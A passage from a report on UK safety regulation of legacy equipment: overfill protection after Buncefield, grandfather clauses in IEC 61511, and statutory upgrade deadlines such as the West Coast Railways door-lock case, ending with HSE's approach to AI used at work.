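The exception covers existing tanks where an independent automatic system would create more serious risks elsewhere. For example, closing a valve too fast can send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipeline. The operator must then show that its alternative, which must still include a SIL 1 system, achieves an equivalent result. The alternative may rely partly on staff if the operator can show that they will respond reliably. High cost or a short remaining life does not qualify a tank for the exception, although an operator could still raise either under the general ALARP test.

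The Group also expects the receiving depot to be able to stop a delivery with its own valves. At Buncefield, the supervisors could stop two of the three pipelines only by telephoning another terminal, triggering a high-level switch or using a call point on a neighbouring site. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into the depot from one of those pipelines rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors knowing. At the new rate, tank space that would have given them ten minutes to respond would have filled in about six.

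Much of the standard concerns what happens after installation. An overfill system may sit idle for years, so a fault can go unnoticed until the system is needed. The operator must test every part, investigate failures, keep records and have someone independent of the design team assess the system. These rules address the missing padlock more directly than the requirement for a second device does.

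### Layer of protection analysis

SIL 1 is the minimum, and a risk assessment determines whether a particular tank needs more. The Group explains how to do this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often an accident will get past every safeguard. For each possible cause, the analyst calculates

**f = I × E × P × M**

where f is the yearly frequency of the harm, I the frequency of the initial failure, E the probability that circumstances allow it to develop, P the probability that every protection layer fails, and M the probability that the spill then causes the harm. The analyst adds up the results for all causes and compares the total with a target.

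A safeguard counts as a protection layer only if it can stop the accident on its own, the operator can check that it works, and it is independent of the initial failure and the other layers. The three gauge alarms on Tank 912 would not have counted as protection against a stuck gauge, because they all relied on its readings.

Suppose five people work at night in an ordinary control room 200 metres from a petrol tank. The Group assumes that an explosion like Buncefield's would kill everyone within 250 metres who is not in a blast-resistant building. The operator's target is one such accident in 100,000 years. The figures in the table are invented, though the first is close to the best an analyst can claim for an ordinary control system under the standard.

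| Step | Gauge alarms only | Separate alarm added |
|---|---|---|
| Level control fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Delivery is large enough to overfill the tank | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate alarm and staff fail to stop the delivery | 1 (no such alarm) | 0.1 |
| Air is still enough for a large cloud | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cloud ignites | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frequency of a fatal explosion | 1 in 400 a year | 1 in 4,000 a year |
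| Further reduction needed | 250 times | 25 times |
| Automatic system required | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |

With the separate alarm, the automatic system must fail no more than once in 25 demands. SIL 1 allows up to one failure in 10, so the operator needs a SIL 1 system that meets the stricter limit.

The result depends on a complete list of causes. HSE reviewed a sample of these analyses and found that operators had not identified all the initial failures. If staff sent petrol to the wrong tank as often as the controls failed, and the same safeguards applied, the second tank would need a 50-fold risk reduction.

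Meeting the target is not enough to demonstrate ALARP. For an accident that kills two to ten people, the Group treats the risk as broadly acceptable only below 1 in a million a year. For 11 to 50 deaths, the boundary is 1 in 10 million. The Buncefield cloud reached a car park on the neighbouring industrial estate, where many more people would have been at risk on a weekday.

In the second case, the automatic system would avert 0.0012 deaths a year. At £2 million per death and a factor of 3, an operator might have to spend up to £7,200 a year, or £144,000 in total for a depot with 20 years left and £36,000 for one with five. Avoided damage could also offset much of the cost. Even if the calculation did not justify the system, an operator would struggle to use that result to avoid SIL 1, because HSE treats good practice as the minimum.

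### Bunds and drainage

In their containment policy of February 2008, the regulators required bunds to be impermeable, with joints and pipe openings that resist fire. A bund should normally hold at least 110% of the capacity of its largest tank or 25% of the capacity of all its tanks, whichever is greater. The Group applied the policy differently to new and existing features:

| Feature | New | Existing |
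|---|---|---|
| Joints in bund walls | Metal waterstops and fireproof joints | Waterstops where practicable, otherwise at least steel cover plates, fire-resistant sealant and regular inspection |
| Pipes through bund walls | Avoid if reasonably practicable, otherwise seal with a steel flange cast into the wall | Older designs may stay, but poorly sealed sleeves need better sealant and steel plates |
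| Bund lining | Impermeable | Improvements subject to an ALARP assessment if the risk is tolerable |
| Outlet valve on a petrol tank | Fire-safe, remotely operated and closes if its control fails | Case-by-case assessment |

Steel plates were a credible compromise because some bunds at Buncefield had them, and joints with plastic waterstops behind the plates survived the fire. Another bund with plates but no waterstops leaked slightly, even though no fire reached it. The Group therefore accepts plates and sealant for fire resistance, but may expect further measures against leaks if the site has little tertiary containment (the drains, lagoons and barriers that catch whatever escapes from the bund).

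Tertiary containment depends on the site's slope, soil and nearby water. Operators first had to assume that the bund would fail or overflow, work out where the liquid would go, and consider basic measures such as kerbs, ramps, drain seals and floating or land-based booms. Some of these measures could be temporary. Whether operators needed larger works, such as a lagoon, depended on a cost-benefit analysis.

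The Group gave owners of existing petrol tanks six months to compare them with the new guidance and nine months, until September 2010, to agree an improvement plan with the Competent Authority. The dates for the work itself depended on each plan. Offshore, by contrast, the law had set one date by which every riser valve had to be in place.

### Why bunds took longer

An overfill system consists mainly of a level sensor, a controller and a means of stopping the flow. An operator can fit these one tank at a time, and each system protects people as soon as it works. To make a bund impermeable, the operator may have to deal with the ground under a full tank, and the Group found no consolidated standard for doing so. Laying clay needs heavy machinery, which may be unsafe around tanks in service. Cutting new waterstops into an old wall can weaken the joint. A rigid seal around a pipe stops it from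 expanding freely, and an old depot may have no room to add a flexible loop.

The Group gives no prices, but it rates a concrete lining as expensive and sprayed concrete as cheap. An operator therefore cannot reject every improvement on the cost of a complete rebuild alone.

Better overfill protection also weakens the case for rebuilding a bund. With the separate alarm and an automatic system that fails once in 25 demands, the second tank in the example would overflow about once in 5,000 years, counting spills that do not ignite in still air:

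0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0002 a year

This figure covers overflows in any weather, whether or not the vapour ignites. It is twice the Group's limit for the worst category of pollution, which its criteria make unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year. If every overflow could cause pollution on that scale, the bund would have to contain at least half of them to meet that limit. Overfill protection does not prevent leaks through a tank's floor, and the Group notes several significant leaks of this kind.

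### Checks on the depots

In its 2009 report, HSE describes reviewing operators' assessments and finding some that simply asserted, without supporting analysis, that remotely operated shut-off valves were not reasonably practicable. Among operators that followed the procedure properly, fitting a remote valve was a worthwhile improvement for those that had only a manual valve where their assessment called for a remote one. Those with a powered valve that would not close on failure could reasonably keep it, provided they protected its cables from fire and tested it rigorously. As with the building that already had an alarm, the existing valve left less risk for better equipment to remove.

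Many assessments of tertiary containment had a similar weakness. Operators calculated how long firefighters could spray water before the existing containment filled up, instead of estimating how much liquid a severe fire would produce. These findings are about the quality of the assessments and do not show how many depots had the right equipment.

By 2011 the industry had agreed to upgrade its large petrol sites systematically, and the COMAH Competent Authority was monitoring progress through its inspection programmes. HSE still lists the Group's 2009 report on its Buncefield page and refers readers to the National Archives for a copy. Because the ALARP duty is continuing, a tank that met the guidance in 2010 may need further work if standards such as BS EN 61511 have since changed.

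## Older safety instrumented systems under IEC 61511 and ISA 84

The automatic overfill systems that fuel depots fitted after Buncefield are safety instrumented systems, which also protect refineries, chemical works and many other plants. The international standard IEC 61511, published in Britain as BS EN 61511, allows an operator to keep a system older than the standard unaltered, but only after determining that it is safe.

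A safety instrumented system has three parts. A sensor measures something such as pressure or liquid level. A logic unit, such as a set of relays or a programmable controller, compares the reading with a limit. A final element, usually a valve, then puts the plant into a safe state, for instance by cutting off the feed to a reactor. Engineers often call such a system a trip.

Engineers rate a trip by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when the plant needs it. Each of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) is a range of this probability:

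| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

### From a US regulation to an international standard

IEC 61511 has a grandfather clause, which lets people keep what they already have when a new rule comes in. It began as a paragraph in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*, a regulation issued in 1992 by the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The regulation requires employers to document that their equipment follows good engineering practice. If they built it to codes no longer in general use, they must instead "determine and document" that it is "designed, maintained,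 inspected, tested, and operating in a safe manner". The wording is unchanged in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the online text of the federal rules.

The International Society of Automation (ISA) published its own standard for safety instrumented systems, ISA 84, in 1996. The engineer Angela Summers explains in Chemical Processing's *Can you safely grandfather your SIS?* (2005) that ISA 84 included a similar clause at OSHA's request. The first edition of IEC 61511, published in 2003, had no such clause. ISA added one when it adopted that edition in 2004, and Gruhn describes this as the only addition. The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, included the American clause, and ISA then adopted that edition unchanged.

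| Text | Clause | Older equipment covered | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation, 1992 | 29 CFR 1910.119(d)(3)(iii) | Built to codes no longer in general use | Employer must determine and document that it is safe |
| ISA 84, 2004 edition | Part 1, clause 1y | Built to codes or practices that predate the standard | Owner or operator must determine that it is safe |
| IEC 61511, 2016 edition | Part 1, clause 5.2.5 | Built to codes or practices that predate the standard | User must determine that it is safe |

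The clause gives credit for earlier good practice, such as compliance with the 1996 standard, according to Process Online's *Legacy systems and today's safety standards*. OSHA takes the same approach to new editions of other standards. *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2016) instructs inspectors that employers need not upgrade their equipment when a standard becomes stricter, unless the new text is explicitly retroactive, but must still determine that the old equipment is safe.

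### What the operator has to determine

ISA's technical report on the 2004 standard, TR84.00.04, divides the work into two steps. The operator first confirms that a hazard analysis has established how much risk reduction each safety function must provide, then verifies that the existing equipment provides it. According to Summers, a draft of the report offered eight methods from committee members for making the determination.

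The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Safety Systems* (2011) sets out a fuller procedure for British plants. The Association is named after IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based.

The work starts with a hazard review, in which engineers, operators and a safety systems specialist list every hazard on the plant and whatever protects against it. A list of existing trips is a useful start but can miss hazards that have no trip. Some companies must also identify which trips protect people, because they have never separated these from trips that protect machinery or output.

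For each trip that protects people, the team works out the required risk reduction, for example by layer of protection analysis, as fuel depots do.

The team then estimates how well the old trip performs. The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems* (2009) describes an adequate trip as one that performs the right action, is reliable enough, and is protected against errors in design, software, maintenance and the use of overrides. A reliability calculation covers only whether the trip is reliable enough. A trip that reliably closes the wrong valve would still fail the review.

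If the trip falls short, the team records the gap and decides whether to test the trip more often, modify it or replace it. The work may wait for a planned shutdown, but the operator must take any reasonably practicable interim measures.

The Association recommends calculations for every system where the consequences or risk are high. At lower-risk plants, the operator can calculate for a representative sample and use recorded evidence and engineering judgement for the rest. The Association argues that applying the whole standard to every old system would remove little risk and divert scarce specialists from more useful work. This is plausible, since much of the standard covers the design of new systems, but the Association gives no figures, and its intended readers include the companies that would pay for the work.

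### A trip that falls short

Suppose an old trip closes the feed valve when the pressure in a reactor rises too far. Without it, an explosion that killed two workers would happen about once in 100 years. The company's target is once in 10,000 years, so the trip's probability of failure on demand must be no more than 0.01.

A stuck valve gives no sign of its condition until someone tests it or the plant needs it. On average, a hidden fault lasts for half the interval between tests, so for a single device

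**PFD ≈ λ × T ÷ 2**

where PFD is the probability of failure on demand, λ the number of hidden dangerous failures a year and T the interval in years. With yearly tests, the sensor contributes 0.004, the relays 0.002 and the valve 0.024. The total is 0.03, three times the requirement, and the explosion would happen about once in 3,300 years.

The table compares the options for a plant with 15 years left. The failure rates and prices are invented.

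| Option | Probability of failure on demand | Explosion once in about | Cost over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the trip as it is | 0.030 | 3,300 years | £0 |
| Test every three months | 0.008 | 12,000 years | £36,000 |
| Add a second valve, keep yearly tests | 0.009 | 11,000 years | £60,000 |
| Add a second valve and test every three months | 0.003 | 35,000 years | £96,000 |
| Replace the whole trip | 0.003 | 33,000 years | £300,000 |

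Testing four times a year reduces the hidden-fault figure to 0.0075. The rest of the total comes from the three extra tests, because the plant runs without the trip for two hours during each one. If each test took 12 hours, no schedule would meet the target. Five tests a year would come closest, with a total of about 0.0115, because the time out of service would offset much of the gain from more frequent testing.

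The second valve sits in the same pipe, so the feed stops if either valve closes. The figure is based on the assumption that one valve failure in ten disables both, for example because dirt clogs them both or a technician makes the same mistake on each. The old sensor and relays still contribute 0.006, so improving the valves alone could not take the trip below that. The second valve might also close by accident and stop production.

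All four improvements meet the target, so the operator has to use the ALARP test to choose between them. At £2 million per death prevented, without discounting, quarterly testing costs about 2.8 times its benefit, the second valve 4.8 times and replacement 18.5 times. With a proportion factor of 3, the operator must test more often but can refuse the rest. With a factor of 10, the second valve would be reasonably practicable on its own, but after the switch to quarterly testing it would prevent only about £3,200 more harm at a cost of £60,000.

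The operator pays for extra tests year by year, so an early closing date does not weaken the case for them. The valve would cost £60,000 at the start, as much as 25 years of extra tests. A plant that will run longer than that could get about the same protection more cheaply from the valve.

The calculation assumes that a test finds every fault. If it misses one in ten, perhaps because technicians never check whether the closed valve leaks, the missed faults would add an average of 0.03 to the probability of failure over ten years without an overhaul. More frequent tests of the same kind would not find them.

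Passing ten yearly tests in a row is also weak evidence that a trip meets its target. A trip with the failure rate in this example has about a 55% chance of doing so, compared with 82% for one that meets the target. In Chemical Processing's *Does Your Existing SIS Get the Job Done?* (2018), Summers suggests pooling the records of similar devices, including those in ordinary control systems. Twenty valves like the one in the example would produce about ten failures in ten years, enough to reveal the problem. But the 61508 Association found that operators of old systems generally do not collect reliability data on individual items, so some may have to start recording it before they can make a sound estimate.

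### What the clause changes in Britain

BS EN 61511 had no grandfather clause before its second edition. CENELEC (2017), the European body for electrical standards, approved that edition without modification, and its members had until April 2020 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The Association had already advised in 2009 that operators need not replace old systems "just because the standard has been published".

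IEC 61511 is good practice in Britain, not law. HSE's board said it would use the parent standard, IEC 61508, as a reference for judging whether an electronic safety system had achieved a reasonably practicable level of safety. An operator can therefore cite IEC 61511's clause on existing systems to show that good practice does not require replacing a system solely because it is old. Inspectors and operators can also use the clause as an agreed question to ask about the system.

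However, the grandfather clause does not change the operator's duty under the 1974 Act. The operator must still prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and HSE expects it to reconsider old plant when a standard becomes stricter. A trip can satisfy the clause and still fall short of the duty, for instance if one cheap extra test a year would halve its probability of failure.

An operator may lawfully run a trip that misses its target if the risk is tolerable and every way of closing the gap would be grossly disproportionate. The operator could not honestly claim that the trip satisfied the clause, and would have to rely on the ALARP argument alone.

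### The myth of exemption

The grandfather clause covers only the installed equipment, though some operators read it as an exemption for old systems. The operator of an old system must still write procedures, train staff, track failures, control changes and audit the work as the standard requires for a new one. A 2011 post on the American Institute of Chemical Engineers website, *what grandfather clause never told me*, tells plant operators to beware the clause's "fine print". By 2018 Summers was calling grandfathering "out of date", since operators must judge old systems by the same performance measures as new ones.

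OSHA cited Formosa Plastics for neglecting this work after an explosion at its plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers in April 2004. It alleged that the company had not documented that control systems installed before 1997 followed good engineering practice. According to the citation, quoted in Control Global's *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs*, nobody maintained, inspected or tested the systems. OSHA also cited the company for failing to determine the SILs it needed, and for not assessing how cuts in maintenance staff affected inspections and tests. The citations do not establish that these controls caused the explosion, but without maintenance and testing the company could not have relied on the clause.

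### What ends the protection

A determination is valid only while its assumptions hold. The operator may have to reopen it after changing the process, the ordinary controls, another safeguard or the trip itself. Test failures can also invalidate it, as can a hazard review that finds a worse accident than the earlier review did.

A trip can become inadequate even if the trip itself has not changed. If a change elsewhere on the example plant doubled the frequency of dangerous pressure rises, the trip would need a probability of failure of 0.005 to meet the same target. Quarterly testing or the second valve alone would not be enough, so the operator would need both or a new trip.

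The US regulation requires employers to revalidate their hazard analyses at least every five years. The 61508 Association recommends reviewing each safety system at least as often, with an interim check of its failures and demands about every two years. IEC 61511 also requires periodic assessments during operation but does not fix the interval.

Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (2018) reports that the second edition requires changes to an existing system to meet IEC 61511. Under the US regulation, replacing a worn valve with one that satisfies the same design specification is a "replacement in kind" and is exempt from the procedure for managing changes. Replacing obsolete relays with a programmable controller or adding a second valve is a modification.

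This rule could discourage partial upgrades. The owner of the old trip can test it more often without altering the equipment, but adding a valve requires a new assessment and more engineering work. If this work raised the valve's cost from £60,000 to £130,000, the valve would cost more than ten times its benefit, and the owner could refuse it even at a proportion factor of 10. The rule has a sound purpose, since a poorly designed modification can disable a working trip, but an operator should count only the assessment the change needs as part of the sacrifice.

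## Deadlines that force upgrade or withdrawal

Under the grandfather clause in IEC 61511, the owner of an old trip must work out whether it is safe enough to keep. With a statutory deadline, ministers or Parliament make that decision instead, and require everyone who owns a certain class of equipment to upgrade it or stop using it by a set date. Anyone who keeps running it without the upgrade after that date commits an offence, even if they can prove that the upgrade would have cost far more than its benefit. Ministers set such deadlines for offshore riser valves and TPWS, and the EU has set one for AI models that were on the market before its rules took effect.

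### Judging a whole class at once

Ministers weigh the cost of a deadline against the risk once, before they make the rule, and for the class as a whole. Suppose 100 plants lack a valve that costs £100,000 to fit. At 20 of them the valve would prevent £80,000 of harm over the plant's remaining life, and at the other 80 only £5,000. Under the ALARP test with a proportion factor of 3, the 20 plants must fit the valve, but the other 80 need not, because there it would cost 20 times its benefit.

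| Rule | Valves fitted | Cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP test, every owner judges correctly | 20 | £2 million | £1.6 million |
| ALARP test, half of the 20 wrongly refuse | 10 | £1 million | £0.8 million |
| Deadline for all 100 plants | 100 | £10 million | £2 million |
| Deadline for the 20 plants only | 20 | £2 million | £1.6 million |

A deadline for all 100 plants makes 80 owners spend £8 million to prevent £400,000 of harm. Ministers can avoid most of that waste by defining the class well, as in the last row. They usually define the class by a simple threshold, such as a pipe's distance from a building or a building's height. An inspector can check this easily, but it is only a rough guide to the risk at any one place.

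The cost estimate can also be wrong for everyone subject to the deadline. In 1999 Railway Gazette estimated that the train protection rules would cost at least £200 million. The estimate more than doubled within two years, but the deadline did not change.

Ministers accept these costs partly because a regulator cannot examine thousands of owners' calculations, so some poorly justified refusals to upgrade go unchallenged, as in the second row. Once a deadline has passed, an inspector only has to check whether the valve is there. A deadline also brings forward upgrades by owners who would otherwise wait for their equipment to wear out. According to ORR's *Revising railway safety regulations* (2014), the 1999 regulations combined train protection with bans on old carriages to push the railway into upgrading its trains. Public alarm about one kind of accident may also be greater than the number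 of deaths would suggest, which is how HSE explains the programme to replace iron gas mains.

### Mark 1 carriages

Most of the carriages that the 1999 regulations banned were Mark 1s. When the government consulted on the ban, about 2,300 were still in passenger service on the main network. Most dated from 1959 to 1974, and three commuter companies ran the majority (Thornton, 2023, in the High Court judgment *West Coast Railway Company Ltd v Office of Rail and Road*).

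Passengers could open the doors of Mark 1 carriages while the train was moving. Two to four people a year died in falls from the carriages, and swinging doors injured many others on platforms. Operators had already fitted central locking, which lets one member of staff lock every door at once, to all InterCity trains, and deaths from slam doors had then fallen from about 18 a year in the early 1990s to about three. Mark 1 carriages also had weak bodies on strong steel underframes, so in a collision one underframe could ride up over the next and cut into the passenger compartment.

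HSE's *Train protection systems and Mark I rolling stock* sets out the dates. By 1 January 2003, owners had to withdraw their Mark 1 carriages, put new bodies on them, or fit interlocking devices to stop the underframes riding over each other in a collision. Owners who fitted the devices still had to withdraw or rebody the carriages by 1 January 2005. Under the ordinary ALARP test, an owner could often have refused a modification that would reduce risk for only two years, but here the alternative was to withdraw the carriages early. From 1 January 2005, the regulations also banned any other carriage with hinged doors unless it had central locking.

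A rough calculation suggests that, without the ban, owners could have made a respectable case for leaving the doors alone until they scrapped the trains. In 2021 ORR found that central locking cost up to £26,250 for each heritage carriage. At that price, locks for 2,300 carriages would have cost about £60 million. Preventing three deaths a year was worth about £6 million a year at the government's 2019 value, so with a proportion factor of 2 the locks would have needed five years of use to pass the test. Many of the carriages were near the end of their lives, and commuter carriages often had more doors than heritage ones, which would have raised the price.

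The ban removed nearly all hinged-door trains from the main line. By 2014 ORR thought commuter trains had become so much safer that the government could repeal the door rule.

### West Coast Railways and the door locks

The regulations do not apply to lines where the speed limit is 25 mph or less throughout, which excludes most heritage railways. The regulator can grant exemptions for heritage trains on the main line, with conditions and a time limit. HSE said in its guidance that it would consider exemptions for excursions where the historic carriages were an essential part of the experience.

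West Coast Railways, the UK's largest operator of heritage train tours, runs the Jacobite steam train between Fort William and Mallaig. In 2012 it received an exemption from the door rule until 31 March 2023. Its stewards shut each door and slid a bolt across on the inside.

Two passengers on other companies' trains died in 2016 and 2018 after putting their heads out of door windows. Although the door rule does not cover windows, the deaths led ORR to look again at the remaining hinged-door trains. It told heritage operators in 2019 that it would grant no more exemptions after March 2023. Its final policy, in 2021, allowed later exemptions in exceptional circumstances. An operator could propose another engineering solution that protected passengers as effectively as central locking, without relying on a person to lock each door, or ask for more time to fit the locks.

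West Coast applied for a new exemption in April 2021. It estimated that locks would cost about £30,000 for each of more than 130 carriages, or at least £3 million. By November 2022 its lawyers had raised the figure to £7 million, including lost revenue, about seven times its average annual profit. They estimated losses to the wider economy at £50 million and called the cost clearly disproportionate to a "vanishingly small risk to safety". West Coast also argued that locked doors could trap passengers after a crash or fire.

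ORR refused the exemption in January 2023 and again, after a review, in March. It already held that the "reasonably practicable" qualification does not apply to the door rule. Cost could therefore affect how long West Coast had to fit the locks, but could not excuse it from fitting them. West Coast also had to prove that its stewards protected passengers as well as locks would, and ORR found its evidence inadequate. The company had scored its risks by judgement and had not estimated the likelihood of a death. It had also had two near misses, one in October 2020 when a train left York with a door open, and one in June 2022 when a passenger at Reading got past a steward and opened a door as the train moved off.

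The High Court rejected all five of West Coast's grounds on 22 December 2023. On most of them, Mrs Justice Thornton asked only whether ORR had acted lawfully and gave weight to its expertise. West Coast also relied on the right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions under the European Convention on Human Rights, which required her to decide for herself whether the refusal struck a fair balance. She agreed that safety standards cannot vary with an operator's ability to pay, but accepted that affordability could matter when a court weighs the effect on a particular owner.

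The judge found that the effect was bearable. West Coast had not proved the £7 million figure, and other operators had avoided losing revenue by doing the work in winter, when the Jacobite does not run. Raising the average return fare by £10, or about a fifth, would bring in about £1 million a year if no passengers stayed away, and the judge had heard that the company had a monopoly and that its customers were not very sensitive to price. Smaller competitors had already paid for locks and passed on the cost, and one complained that West Coast could run more cheaply because it had not paid for them.

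The court's comparison of cost and safety is less convincing. ORR had calculated that locks for four trains, the most that any heritage company was thought to run in a day, would cost about £1.4 million, and the judge noted that this was well below the £2 million value of preventing one death. That comparison is useful only if the locks would prevent about one death, and neither ORR's cost assessment nor West Coast's application estimated how many they would prevent. At £30,000 each, locks for 120 carriages would cost £3.6 million. If ALARP requires spending up to 10 times the value of the benefit, the locks would be justified over 20 years of use if they prevented about one death every 110 years. If it requires spending only up to twice the value, they would have to prevent about one every 22 years. The near misses make one death every 110 years plausible, but one every 22 years is less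 certain. West Coast might therefore have won an ordinary ALARP argument, but the regulations did not allow that argument.

Readly (2024) reported that the exemption ended on 10 January 2024. West Coast Railways suspended the Jacobite that year, and RailAdvent quotes ORR as disappointed that the company had sold tickets without knowing whether it would get another exemption. The service later ran with newer carriages, which need a diesel locomotive to power their air conditioning. In April 2026 the company conceded, announcing in *The Jacobite* (2026) that it would fit central locking to every Mark 1 carriage it uses on the main line.

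West Coast still disputed the price. The Independent's *The real-life Hogwarts Express steam train at risk of cuts* (2026) gives £7 million for 120 carriages, more than twice ORR's maximum per carriage. Dartford (2026), in *Hogwarts Express train risks being derailed AGAIN over health and safety rules*, gives more than £5 million and says the company wanted to run the old carriages without locks that summer while it began the work. ORR replied that the plan's feasibility and timetable still needed work. The Jacobite resumed running on 1 June 2026, according to European Rail Timetable's *Newslines June 8, 2026* (2026).

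### Iron gas mains

Iron gas pipes can fail, and gas that leaks into a building can explode. In 2002 HSE introduced a programme to take every iron main within 30 metres of a building out of use within 30 years. *Investing in mains replacement is key*, an article by IGEM, the gas engineers' professional body, says that modern plastic pipes are replacing most of these mains.

FH Publishing's *Iron Risk* puts the length of Britain's iron mains at 72,000 km. Replacing them in 30 years would mean laying about 2,400 km a year, so no company could have met a single early deadline like the one for riser valves. The long programme lets companies deal with the most dangerous pipes first, but some households live near an iron main for 30 years longer than others.

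Transco, which then ran the gas network, had its own replacement programme, and the Health and Safety Commission proposed a new regulation to give it legal effect. HSE now applies the programme through an enforcement policy that it renews every few years. HSE's *Enforcement policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2026 to 2031* allows for efficiency, environmental and customer service considerations, as long as the public stays safe. The energy regulator, Ofgem, includes the work in the price controls that limit what gas companies may charge. Gas companies can therefore recover much of the cost from customers, so they have less reason to resist the programme than heritage railways have to resist fitting door locks.

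The programme enters its last six years in 2026. Compulsory work can delay other safety work. HSE had separately ordered Transco to replace its medium-pressure ductile iron mains by 31 December 2002, and Hansard (2003) records that Transco cut its forecast for replacing other mains in 2002/03 because it was concentrating on the compulsory work. If some of those other mains were more dangerous, the order made the public less safe in the short term.

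### Work equipment

The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 cover equipment at almost every workplace, from hand tools to factory presses. The 1992 regulations they replaced gave employers until the end of 1996 to bring older equipment up to most of the 1992 standards. The 1998 regulations added rules on mobile equipment, such as protection for drivers if a vehicle rolls over. These rules applied at once to machines that an employer brought into use from 5 December 1998, but only from 5 December 2002 to machines it already had.

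Employers can still use cost as an argument against fitting rollover protection to older machines. Under regulation 26, an employer need not provide it on a machine already in use before 5 December 1998 if doing so is not reasonably practicable. Newer machines are exempt only on narrower grounds, for example where the protection would increase the overall risk. An old dumper truck can therefore lawfully work without a protective frame that the employer would have to provide on a new one, and the exception has no closing date. Because the regulation states this concession explicitly, the employer does not have to rely on HSE's guidance.

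### Unsafe cladding

The fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people in June 2017 after it spread through the cladding, the outer layer fixed to the building's walls. By mid-2026 the government had identified 4,310 residential buildings with unsafe cladding, and owners had finished repairing only 35% of them, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Building safety update* (2026). Repairs to about 2,800 buildings were still unfinished.

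The government's planned Remediation Bill would require buildings over 18 metres tall to be safe by the end of 2029 and those between 11 and 18 metres by the end of 2031. Owners repaired roughly 170 buildings a year in the nine years after the Grenfell Tower fire, and would have to repair about 500 a year to meet the 2031 deadline.

The Bill was in the 2026 King's Speech but was not yet law in June. According to Pinsent Masons, the government had delayed it, and Scotland has a separate programme. Until Parliament passes the Bill, the dates are government policy. In February the housing minister gave a looser version of the target, under which owners of buildings over 11 metres will face enforcement unless the building is finished or has a firm completion date by the end of 2029 (Dixon (2026), in *High Rise Flats*, a written answer to Parliament).

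The owner of a block of flats may be an investment company that had no part in designing the walls and does not occupy the building, and several parties can argue for years over who should pay. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website says the Bill will make clear which buildings need work and who must do it. Foot Anstey's *Legal deadline confirmed* explains that councils and other public bodies could do the work if an owner did not. An inspector enforcing ALARP at a factory rarely has to settle who the dutyholder is, so for flats the Bill's provisions on who does the work may matter as much as its dates.

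Public money makes a fixed date easier to defend because owners bear less of the cost. HCR Law's *New remediation bill aiming to tackle unsafe cladding* reports £5.15 billion in government funding and an estimated £4.2 billion from 53 developers. If both sums cover the same 4,310 buildings, they average about £2.2 million a building. A levy on new construction, due to start in October 2026, should raise more than £3.4 billion.

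An owner who misses the date without a reasonable excuse could face an unlimited fine or prison. The courts will have to decide what counts as a reasonable excuse, and they may still allow some arguments about cost. An owner who had applied for a grant and was waiting for scaffolding would have a fair claim to a reasonable excuse. Thinking the work too expensive for the risk should not be enough, because the deadline would then become another version of the ALARP test.

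### The general duty before and after the date

A deadline sets the latest date for a measure, but the general duty can require it earlier. If a railway company could reasonably have fitted locks in 2001, waiting until the end of 2004 could still have been an offence under the 1974 Act. An owner that needs the time must also take cheaper precautions in the meantime, such as extra platform staff or a warning on each door.

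Duty holders have to do more than meet the deadline. Under HSE's railway guidance, the company that runs the track should consider train protection at places the regulations leave out, such as the approaches to tunnels and viaducts, where a collision could be unusually serious. ORR expects heritage operators to keep their trained stewards and warnings even after they fit central locking. Cadent's *Tier 1 Stubs Re-opener Application* (2024), a funding request from a gas network, distinguishes the iron mains programme from the company's duty to act on any pipe in an unsuitable condition, so a leaking main due for replacement in 2031 needs attention now.

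An operator exempt from the ban must still meet the general duty. West Coast was running under a temporary exemption while its case awaited a hearing. ORR inspectors rode the Jacobite unannounced in June 2023 after a tip-off, found faults in how staff operated the doors, and served a prohibition notice. A second visit in July led ORR to withdraw the exemption until the company had retrained staff, rewritten its instructions and replaced the warning labels. ORR was satisfied after another inspection in August.

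Exemptions can make a statutory scrapping date an unreliable guide to how long equipment will stay in use. This matters under the duty because such a date seems to give the owner the fixed closing date that ONR asks for, and so a good reason to refuse expensive interim measures. ORR's *Mark 1 and hinged door rolling stock exemptions* lists nine operators that may still run Mark 1 carriages, until dates between 2028 and 2030, though only one of them has an exemption from the door rule. An owner that rejected a safety measure in 2000 because its carriages had to be withdrawn by 2005 could have underestimated their remaining life by 25 years.

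## Rules for AI models already in service

No regulator has applied the ALARP test specifically to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In Britain, the 1974 Act covers AI mainly by regulating the employers who use it and the companies that supply it for use at work. The EU has given companies that develop and serve the models a deadline to make older ones comply with its rules, and California requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

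### AI at work in Britain

HSE set out its position on AI in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Because the 1974 Act sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, HSE applies it whatever technology an employer uses. An employer must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce the risk, including the risk from cyber attacks, so far as is reasonably practicable.

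HSE still treats AI risk as novel and hopes employers will manage it like any other risk as benchmarks develop. It plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27. Until regulators recognise good practice for AI, employers have to work more from first principles. Draft board minutes published by HSE (2026) record that inspectors are alert to the use of AI but dutyholders must identify and manage the risks themselves.

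HSE's statement does not distinguish between a model an employer already uses and one it is about to adopt, so the usual continuing duty applies. An employer has to reconsider an old model when a safer one becomes available, and the conclusion can differ from the one it would reach for an old plant.

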